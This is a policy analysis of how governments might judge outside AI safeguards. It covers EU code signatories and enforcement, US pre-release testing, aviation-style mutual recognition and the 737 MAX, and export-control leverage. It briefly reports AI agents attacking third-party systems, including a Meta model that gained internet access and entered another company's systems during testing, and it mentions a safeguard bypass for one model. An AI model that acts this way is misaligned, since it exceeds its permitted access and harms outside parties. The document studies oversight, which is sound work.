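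xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In the statement reported by The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety, but it objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It notes that xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Partial signature is useful to a negotiator because it separates an objection to safety rules from an objection to everything attached to them.

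No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not signed. They have given little public explanation. Several distribute their models mainly as free downloads, and a company with little revenue in Europe does not benefit much from a smoother relationship with the regulator there.

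In July 2026 Meta did sign a separate EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Help Net Security reports that the Commission's first list of signatories to that code had more than 180 organisations. The law requires labelling whether or not a company signs, and a platform such as Facebook benefits when other companies' software marks images in a form the platform can detect. Labelling is therefore largely a coordination problem, whereas signing the safety chapter would mean accepting outside scrutiny of Meta's own models.

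In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards this division. The exemption removes some documentation duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

Muse Spark Open may be too large to qualify. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. A model of this size would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta and other leading developers have trained models on tens of trillions of tokens, so Muse Spark Open could plausibly fall on either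 side of that threshold. Meta cited security and performance as its reasons for keeping its strongest model closed, and there is no direct evidence that European law was the reason.

### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used them on 24 August, when it sent developers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, writes that the office now expects developers to have signed the code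 or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

Virkkunen said that the Commission sent requests on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and requests on copyright and training data to about 20 companies. According to Mondaq, the second group had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission thus appears to have chosen them for these omissions, and not simply for not signing the code. In dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies asked for information.

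The safety questions covered independent outside evaluation, and Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent guidance on how to carry it out. The code calls for this evaluation, but the Act does not expressly require it. If any of the ten had not signed the code's safety chapter, the Commission was still asking them about a practice the chapter contains.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

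In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced any fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The US government, which has threatened trade measures over EU digital rules, will probably object if the Commission goes ahead.

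OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole code, so signing does not prevent an investigation. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Samaa TV's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party service during evaluation* describes how a Meta model gained internet access through a configuration error and entered another company's systems. Reports of the planned proceedings do not mention Meta, possibly because its incident was smaller or because the Commission is handling it privately. There is no public sign yet that companies outside the code face the closer scrutiny the Commission warned of, although most of that scrutiny would take place in confidential correspondence.

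### What signatories and non-signatories publish and test

Independent assessments generally rate signatories above other firms. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. The table compares two 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, one from before companies signed the code and one from after.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | Code |
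|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | signed |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | signed |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | signed |
| xAI | D | D | safety chapter only |
| Meta | D | D | not signed |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D | not signed |
| DeepSeek | F | D | not signed |

The gap already existed in July 2025, when the code was only just appearing, so the code cannot have created it. More likely, companies with established safety practices found the code easy to sign. The gap also did not clearly widen afterwards. Two signatories' grades rose slightly, but the two Chinese companies that had not signed rose from an F to a D. The graders also changed some of their criteria between editions, so small changes in grades don't mean much.

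A second measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the seven companies that have signed the whole code averaged 49, and the other six averaged just over 30. Without IBM, which scored 95, the signatories averaged 42. Mistral, which signed the whole code, scored 18, below two of the companies that did not, Meta at 31 and DeepSeek at 32. Meta and Mistral had scored 60 and 55 the year before. Stricter criteria explain part of both falls, but Mistral's score fell further than Meta's even though Mistral had signed.

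Both indexes predate the Commission's enforcement powers, so they measure what companies did when a breach of the rules carried no fine. They also do not cover some of the code's main requirements. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of its most advanced models, but does not have to publish them in full. The code could therefore have given regulators more information without making more of it public.

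xAI offers the best evidence that the code changed conduct, though it is still thin. The company released Grok 4 in early July 2025 without a safety report, said on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter, and published a report on the model dated 20 August. The timing fits an effect of the code. But researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised xAI for the missing report, and that criticism may have been enough.

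Companies outside the code publish similar documents because of other commitments and laws. Meta and Zhipu both signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which called for published safety frameworks, and Meta published one in February 2025. Since January 2026, California's S.B. 53 has required the largest frontier developers, including Meta, xAI and OpenAI, to publish such a framework. Illinois has approved a law that also requires third-party evaluation, according to CSIS. These rules make it harder to tell what the code itself achieves, because companies inside and outside it increasingly have to do the same things.

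Meta also tests its models, and it published its own account of this, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, on 8 April 2026, the day it launched its first Muse model. The August incident happened during tests by Irregular, an independent company that also tested Anthropic's models. Irregular said the same fault in its test environment caused incidents at both companies. Firms that have not signed can therefore have outside testing too, and signing did not make the tests safer. Meta differs more clearly from the signatories in what it discloses. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta released no performance data for Muse Wonder, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish long reports with their major models. However, both companies published such reports before the code existed, so the code is not why they began.

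The code can more plausibly explain differences in what companies send the AI Office, such as standardized model reports and details of outside evaluations. Only the office can compare this material across companies. It could publish a summary of the comparison without naming the developers, which would give other governments better evidence of what the code achieves than any public index can.

### Washington's request to test Meta's models

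Meta has also remained outside testing agreements in the United States, where no federal law requires developers to submit their models for testing. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part, but this did not include Meta. By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments.

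On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Later that month the New York Times reported that officials had been emailing Meta asking it to join. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the reviews as voluntary "at least in name".

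That description seems fair, because developers had just seen the government use export controls against Anthropic. But Anthropic already had a testing agreement, so developers could also see that cooperation did not guarantee access to customers. A company that expects restrictions whether or not it cooperates has less reason to open its models to inspection.

In August the White House invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss voluntary tests of how well their models can hack, according to Asianet Newsable's *META, GOOGL Stocks In Focus*. Officials had not said how they would report the results or whether the public would see them. Samaa TV, citing Reuters, reported that officials had indicated the tests would not cover models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama. These models arguably most need testing before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. With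 this exemption, Meta could join the scheme and still release its open models without a government test.

As of early December, neither Meta nor the US government appears to have announced an agreement on pre-release review. Meta signed the White House accord in September, but the accord does not call for government testing. Until Meta or the US government confirms an agreement, other governments should not assume that American officials have tested Meta's closed models, including Muse Wonder.

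## Checking whether an outsider's safeguards are equivalent

If American officials test Meta's closed models, every other government will have to decide whether to rely on the results. Members face a similar decision whenever an outsider claims that its safeguards protect people as well as the members' standard does. The outsider's written rules aren't enough to decide this, because strict rules achieve little if the office that applies them has too few engineers or sees only what a company chooses to show.

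### Four checks, in order

It makes sense to compare the rules first, since this takes little work and may end the inquiry early. For each duty in the members' standard, the reviewer looks for an outsider's rule that controls the same hazard, and notes what evidence a company must produce and what happens if it fails to. The wording can differ. If the standard calls for private third-party testers and the outsider uses a government laboratory, the protection may be just as good. If the outsider has no test for a hazard, it can add one, or the members can run their own.

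Next, members need to check that the body applying the rules has the legal power to refuse approval, staff who understand the technology, access to the product and some independence from the companies it examines. Members can learn a good deal by giving the body a product whose faults they already know and seeing whether it finds them. For AI, the product could be a model that members have secretly trained to misbehave in certain circumstances.

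Members then sample the body's past results, repeating some tests and reading the files behind others. They should choose the sample themselves. If 10% of the outsider's approvals are faulty, a reviewer who recognises every fault has an 88% chance of finding at least one faulty approval among twenty randomly chosen files. If only 2% are faulty, the chance drops to 33%. Random sampling usually reveals recurring faults but will often miss a single dangerous mistake, so members should also select some of the most critical approvals for review.

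Finally, members review the safeguards again after an accident, a near miss or a major change at the body. They should agree in advance which events start a review, because an ally will find reasons to postpone it during a crisis.

### Accepting a test result but not the rule

Suppose an outsider approves any model that refuses at least 95% of dangerous requests in a standard test, while the members require 99%. The outsider's laboratory finds that a model refuses 97%. A member that accepts the outsider's rules must let the model in, because it passed under them. If a member accepts only the laboratory's results, it trusts the 97% figure but turns the model away because its own rules require 99%.

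Accepting an outsider's test results saves the cost of repeating them and leaves each government free to set its own level of protection. Accepting an outsider's rules is a larger step, which the EU takes when it decides that another country's law protects personal data adequately. The outsider's laboratory can instead apply the members' rule on their behalf. It would then test against the 99% requirement and report a failure, which the members would accept. Aircraft certification relies heavily on this method.

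### How the United States and Europe divide the work

The United States and the European Union have had an aviation safety agreement since May 2011. The agencies involved are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each side is outside the other's certification system, though not outside international aviation law, so each has to check whether the other's safeguards are equivalent to its own.

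Under Article 4 of the FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's findings that an aircraft complies, but need not accept the other's standards unless an annex provides for it. The two sides write an annex only when they agree that their rules and practices are "sufficiently compatible", and the annex has to deal with the technical differences that remain.

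The agency in the manufacturer's home country does most of the checking. For a Boeing aircraft, the FAA checks the design against American rules and can also recommend that EASA, its European counterpart, find that it meets European ones. EASA gives that recommendation the same weight as its own finding. The FAA and EASA's current *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* divide projects into Basic and Non-Basic. The importing agency approves Basic projects through a streamlined process and examines Non-Basic ones more closely. EASA publishes a list of safety topics for large aeroplanes, and an American project that affects any of them counts as Non-Basic.

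Each agency can observe the other's internal quality audits if their joint board thinks it necessary. The agencies must tell each other about significant changes in their legal powers, key staff, technical training and use of delegation. The importing agency also audits a sample of streamlined approvals at its own offices, and can ask for the complete file and follow up with a visit. These audits are meant to improve the procedures, and should not reopen an existing certificate unless they reveal an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

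If a safety problem appears, either side can act immediately and has up to 15 days to inform the other. To suspend recognition, a side must first consult the other and, if still dissatisfied, give 30 days' notice that it will stop accepting the disputed type of finding. Certificates issued before the suspension remain valid. An AI arrangement could also separate urgent action from suspension, because a government may need to block one dangerous model immediately without ending its whole relationship with the outsider.

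The treaty also covers work that the agencies delegate to companies. Each side recognised the delegation systems the other had in 2011 as equivalent, and newer ones must go through confidence-building measures. EASA therefore agreed to treat a finding that a Boeing employee made on the FAA's behalf as if an FAA official had made it.

### How reliance on the American certificate failed

In June 2012 Boeing applied to both agencies for approval of the 737 MAX, which put larger engines on an airliner from the 1960s. Both approved it in March 2017. The new design included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights MCAS responded to a wrong reading from a single sensor that measures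 the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) complains that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. EASA's engineers had concentrated on the new features they knew about, such as the engines, electronically controlled wing spoilers and cockpit displays.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA, too, had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess Boeing's proposed certification work. After the crashes, the FAA had invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of the EU and China, to join it in reviewing how it had certified the flight controls. They found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the compliance findings to a unit inside Boeing. The FAA office supervising this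 unit may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing the FAA's work.

During development, MCAS changed from a relatively mild system for high-speed turns into a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speed, but some certification documents still described the earlier version. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it.

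EASA relied on the FAA, which relied partly on Boeing. If EASA had asked only for more of the FAA's files, it would probably have received the same incomplete account. A government that recognises an outsider's approvals should therefore find out who did the tests and speak to some of those people directly.

It is less clear how far the recognition agreement was to blame. Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced European involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). But more involvement might not have been enough, because a second regulator's review is only useful if it is deep enough to find what the first one missed. In the original validation, EASA paid attention to how Boeing applied the rules on electrical wiring, and the aircraft still entered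 service with wiring that broke them.

EASA also kept relying on the FAA after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots which procedure to follow if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. EASA adopted it the same day. The aircraft stayed in service, and a second one crashed four months later. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA suspended flights on 12 March, and the United States followed on 13 March. The agreement had allowed EASA to act alone throughout, but EASA first did so after the second crash.

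### What European regulators examined for themselves

EASA spent more than 20 months on its own investigation. It asked Boeing and the FAA for information but drew its own conclusions. It audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer, and its pilots flew the aircraft and the simulator. It also looked well beyond MCAS, in case Boeing had made similar mistakes elsewhere.

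| What EASA examined | What it found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that could push the nose down unprompted | Damage to one bundle of wires could do it | Boeing had to separate the wires before flights resumed |
| Flight without MCAS | The aircraft stayed stable and could land safely | Boeing kept MCAS, which the aircraft needs to comply fully with stability rules, with new safeguards |
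| Pilots' workload after a sensor failure | Too high under the original procedure | New procedure and compulsory training |
| Combinations of failures, in the simulator | Some results differed from Boeing's documents, though none was unsafe | Boeing agreed to improve its analysis |
| Autopilot use near the ground | Boeing had not justified assuming that pilots notice a fault in half a second | EASA based the minimum height on a full second |
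| High-precision approaches with faulty sensors | Boeing had not tested them suitably | EASA prohibited these approaches |

Ky said EASA had not relied on others for its flight tests and simulator sessions. As a partial exception, it used other authorities' tests for one failure case because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021 and left some improvements for later, including a more reliable way to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

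A comparison of American and European rules would not have revealed several of these faults. The wiring broke an existing rule, and the doubtful assumption about pilots was found only when somebody asked for the evidence behind it. The joint review added that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety, because complex systems can interact in ways the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. That is probably even more true of frontier AI, where the rules are newer and the tests less mature.

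Ky promised a more independent European role in judging American aircraft. EASA has since added system safety requirements to its list of topics that need closer examination, possibly in response to the accidents. But the current procedures are still meant to reduce the importing agency's involvement, and they require tracking the hours it spends on each Non-Basic project. The latest amended version took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. Duplicating every test would be very expensive, so EASA kept relying on the FAA's work even after a bad failure.

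### What AI evaluators have agreed so far

Governments have no comparable agreement for AI. The closest is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public institutes and offices in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. China is not a member.

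The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the exercises aimed to refine the members' testing methods. They did not certify any model. The United States is not on the published participant lists for the second and third exercises, so those exercises provide little evidence of whether American tests match the others.

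In July 2026 the members completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. The guidance grew out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members reached what NIST (2026), the American standards agency, called a "preliminary consensus".

The guidance is most useful on what makes two results comparable. Evaluators should score every model's answers with the same criteria and graders, but they may need different prompts for each model if the aim is to find the most it can do. A prompt that works well for one model may not reveal what another is capable of, so two competent institutes could test the same model and get different scores. Under the guidance, evaluators who refine their prompts or scoring should record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether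 the test was fair. They should also check automatic grading against human judgement on a sample of answers.

But the guidance leaves out much of what an equivalence decision would need. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or how to interpret results. Two institutes could agree that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether that makes it too dangerous to release. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

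The guidance also does not oblige members to accept each other's results, and it gives them no way to check each other's competence. Even a competent institute can lose access to a model, as Britain's did. Secrecy will also be a difficulty. In an article summarised by AISI, Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation but withholding dangerous material, such as questions about chemical weapons. That is sensible for the public, but a government asked to rely on the result will need to see some of the withheld material in confidence.

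### Recognition between Britain and Canada, and under the AI Act

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. In the Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promised to collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Such standards could support recognition later, but neither government found the other's safeguards equivalent to its own or agreed to accept the other's test results.

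The partnership makes some of the later checks easier. The two countries will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and share sensitive reports through intelligence channels. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their 2024 partnership already provided for staff exchanges and shared computing, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, so the work on recognition standards is the more notable addition. If they want to move towards recognition, both institutes could test the same model separately and compare results only after both have finished. Canada signed the Call for Control at its launch and Britain did not, so this would also show how a member and an outsider can build trust through testing.

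Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already lets an assessment body in a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of a *notified body*, an organisation that checks whether products meet EU requirements. The foreign body must meet the Act's own conditions for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance" (European Commission, *Article 39*). It would apply the EU's rules, so the article does not recognise foreign law.

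Article 39 belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which covers uses such as recruitment software and some medical devices. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* notes that the Act defines conformity assessment in terms of the high-risk requirements. A laboratory that qualified under the article could not, on that basis, clear a frontier model for the European market. Its role would be limited even for high-risk systems, because the Act lets many providers assess their own systems. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, but it has no effect without a mutual recognition agreement with another country. The European Commission's *Recital 127* urges the Commission to seek such agreements.

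### How much a clean result proves

Even a good test misses some breaches, so a clean result should lower suspicion without removing it. Suppose members think there is a 10% chance that an outsider is in serious breach. Their test detects 70% of serious breaches and wrongly accuses 5% of outsiders that comply. The chance that an outsider with a clean result is nonetheless in breach is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = about 3.4%

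The table shows what would happen with 1,000 outsiders, 100 of them in breach, if each outsider chose which models, files or staff the testers saw and detection fell to 20%.

| | Testers choose | Outsider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches detected | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Breaches with a clean result | 30 | 80 |
| Compliant outsiders with a clean result | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance of a breach after a clean result | 3.4% | 8.6% |
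| Chance of a breach after a failed result | 61% | 31% |

When the outsider chooses what is tested, a clean result barely changes the original estimate of 10%, so members learn almost nothing. The test still looks the same on paper and may cost as much. EASA was in roughly this position in 2017 because it examined the novelties that others had pointed out, though they need not have deceived it.

Even when the testers choose, 45 of the 115 outsiders that fail are innocent, so it would be rash to end recognition automatically after one failure. It would be reasonable to demand a second test quickly.

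If members will tolerate only a 2% chance of a breach after a clean result, they need a test that detects about 83% of breaches, or they can run two tests that each detect 70%. Two clean results would leave about a 1.1% chance of a breach, but only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same incomplete description of the product, the second test adds little.

Nobody knows the true detection rates for dangerous behaviour in frontier models, but the models with planted faults described earlier can be used to estimate them. If an outsider's institute finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate is probably between 48% and 85%, and it may be lower for faults that nobody thought to plant.

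### When good behaviour proves little

An outsider that passes every check might have behaved just as well without an agreement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaty promises, even when nobody punishes breaches, because many treaties require only slightly more than states would have done anyway. They called the size of this change the depth of cooperation. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from states' good compliance that enforcement mattered little. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states have more to gain by cheating.

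This is a strong argument against counting compliance as success, but depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about how to estimate this for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 Simmons found that countries that had accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions than other countries in similar economic conditions, and concluded that the commitment influenced them.

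In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein objected that the countries that accepted the obligation were already different from those that did not. The Fund encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before they accepted, so acceptance was partly a sign that a country was ready to comply. When she modelled the decision to accept as well as later conduct, the estimated effect of the treaty itself became much smaller. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that von Stein's result depended on fragile statistical assumptions. They compared countries that had accepted with closely matched countries that had not, and still found an effect. But matching cannot account for a government's private intention to open its economy if the data contain no sign of it. Commitments probably have some effect, but a simple comparison of members with non-members probably exaggerates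 it.

A government that only wants to know whether an outsider's safeguards work today has little need to know why they work. A procedure that identifies careful outsiders is useful even if it doesn't change how any of them behave. Members need to know why the safeguards work when they decide how much to offer in return, or ask whether the safeguards would last if the outsider's interests changed.

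To show that recognition has an effect, members need to compare the change among recognised outsiders with the change among similar unrecognised ones. Suppose the share of releases with outside testing rises from 60% to 80% at recognised developers and from 55% to 70% at similar unrecognised ones. Recognition then accounts for about 5 percentage points of the rise (20 minus 15). Looking only at the recognised developers would give an estimate of 20 points, and comparing the two groups only at the end would give 10. The 5-point estimate is credible only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, which members can partly check against earlier years. The starting figures should predate negotiations, because an outsider may improve its safeguards in order to qualify.

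There are too few frontier developers for such averages to be reliable. Members will mostly have to rely on the signs of real influence listed in the first section. They should look for these signs in duties that neither the outsider's customers nor any other law required. One clear sign would be a developer holding back a profitable model because it failed an agreed test.

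## When the outsider controls the technology

A state that supplies something the members can't do without has little to fear from exclusion, because excluding it would hurt them too much. The United States is in this position with frontier AI and cloud computing, and China with rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets. Such a state can also pressure the members by keeping evidence from their inspectors, cutting off their supply, or punishing them for enforcing their rules. Sometimes the members lower their requirements without any pressure, to keep the supply coming.

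### Keeping new models from British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and the most important companies are American.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the institute. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. Anthropic said only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee.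 He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still examine models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official gave as one reason that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day, but the British government played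 down its importance. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, it said the institute was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

The White House relented within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the change. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives had talked. Neither account explains what Washington wanted or received in return.

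Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual length is uncertain, as the gap may have begun three weeks earlier with Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic did not say publicly that the White House had asked it to withhold that model. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

| Model | What is known about the institute's access |
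|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tested before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly covered by the White House request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test on 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested without its public safeguards, but possibly after release |

The fourth row relies on Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which connects the request with the models that the two companies launched on 22 September. Argon is weak evidence that access had returned, because it is a Google model and the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence, because a tester needs close cooperation from the developer to examine a model with its safeguards against cyberattacks removed. It broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network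 in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Narayan did not say whether the institute had ever received Mythos 5.1.

The American government had some reason to review models first, to check what they could do to its own networks before a foreign agency got hold of them. But the request, as reported, set no deadline for the American review. If the review ends after a model goes on sale, the foreign institute can no longer find faults before the public encounters them. And if Washington chooses which models the institute sees, good results on those models prove little about the others.

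### Cutting off supply

The US government had already shown Anthropic how quickly it could act. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it an export control directive. The directive applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

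Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same without any bypass. Within days, more than 100 security specialists made a similar argument in an open letter, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't judge who was right about the risk.

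Britain's institute had tested both models before release, as a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The tests did not protect British users. The US government did not have to ask whether a foreign evaluator thought the safeguards were adequate.

CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government pre-release access to its models, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions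 on Anthropic AI Models*. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's customers abroad therefore regained the models on terms their own governments had no part in setting.

The June order did not aim to change any foreign rule. China has used its supply of rare earths more directly as a bargaining tool. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refines about 90% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes an even larger share of the magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to exports to every country. In May, China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a Chicago assembly plant for a week, and Suzuki interrupted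 production of a small car in Japan, even though Japan had not started the dispute.

That June the United States agreed to lift several of its own restrictions, including one on software for designing chips, in return for a better flow of rare earths. In late September Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign-made goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The two sides traded concessions again after Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 30 October, each suspending its new restrictions for a year. The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, so a company relying on them would need to check what replaced them. China's April licensing requirements stayed in force throughout.

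This is strong evidence that a supply cut can make a government give up a rule, because the two suspensions were parts of one published bargain. But China was also under pressure from Trump's threat of an extra 100% tariff, and it gave up its new controls too.

### Europe's three decisions on American data protection

European law allows companies to send personal data freely to another country if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The Commission has made this finding for the United States three times, each time only for companies that promise to follow an agreed set of principles.

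| Decision | Main safeguard against surveillance | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour, 2000 | None of substance, since American security needs overrode the principles | Annulled in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield, 2016 | Written assurances and an ombudsperson in the State Department | Annulled in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 | Presidential order limiting surveillance, and a new review court | Upheld at first instance in September 2025 |

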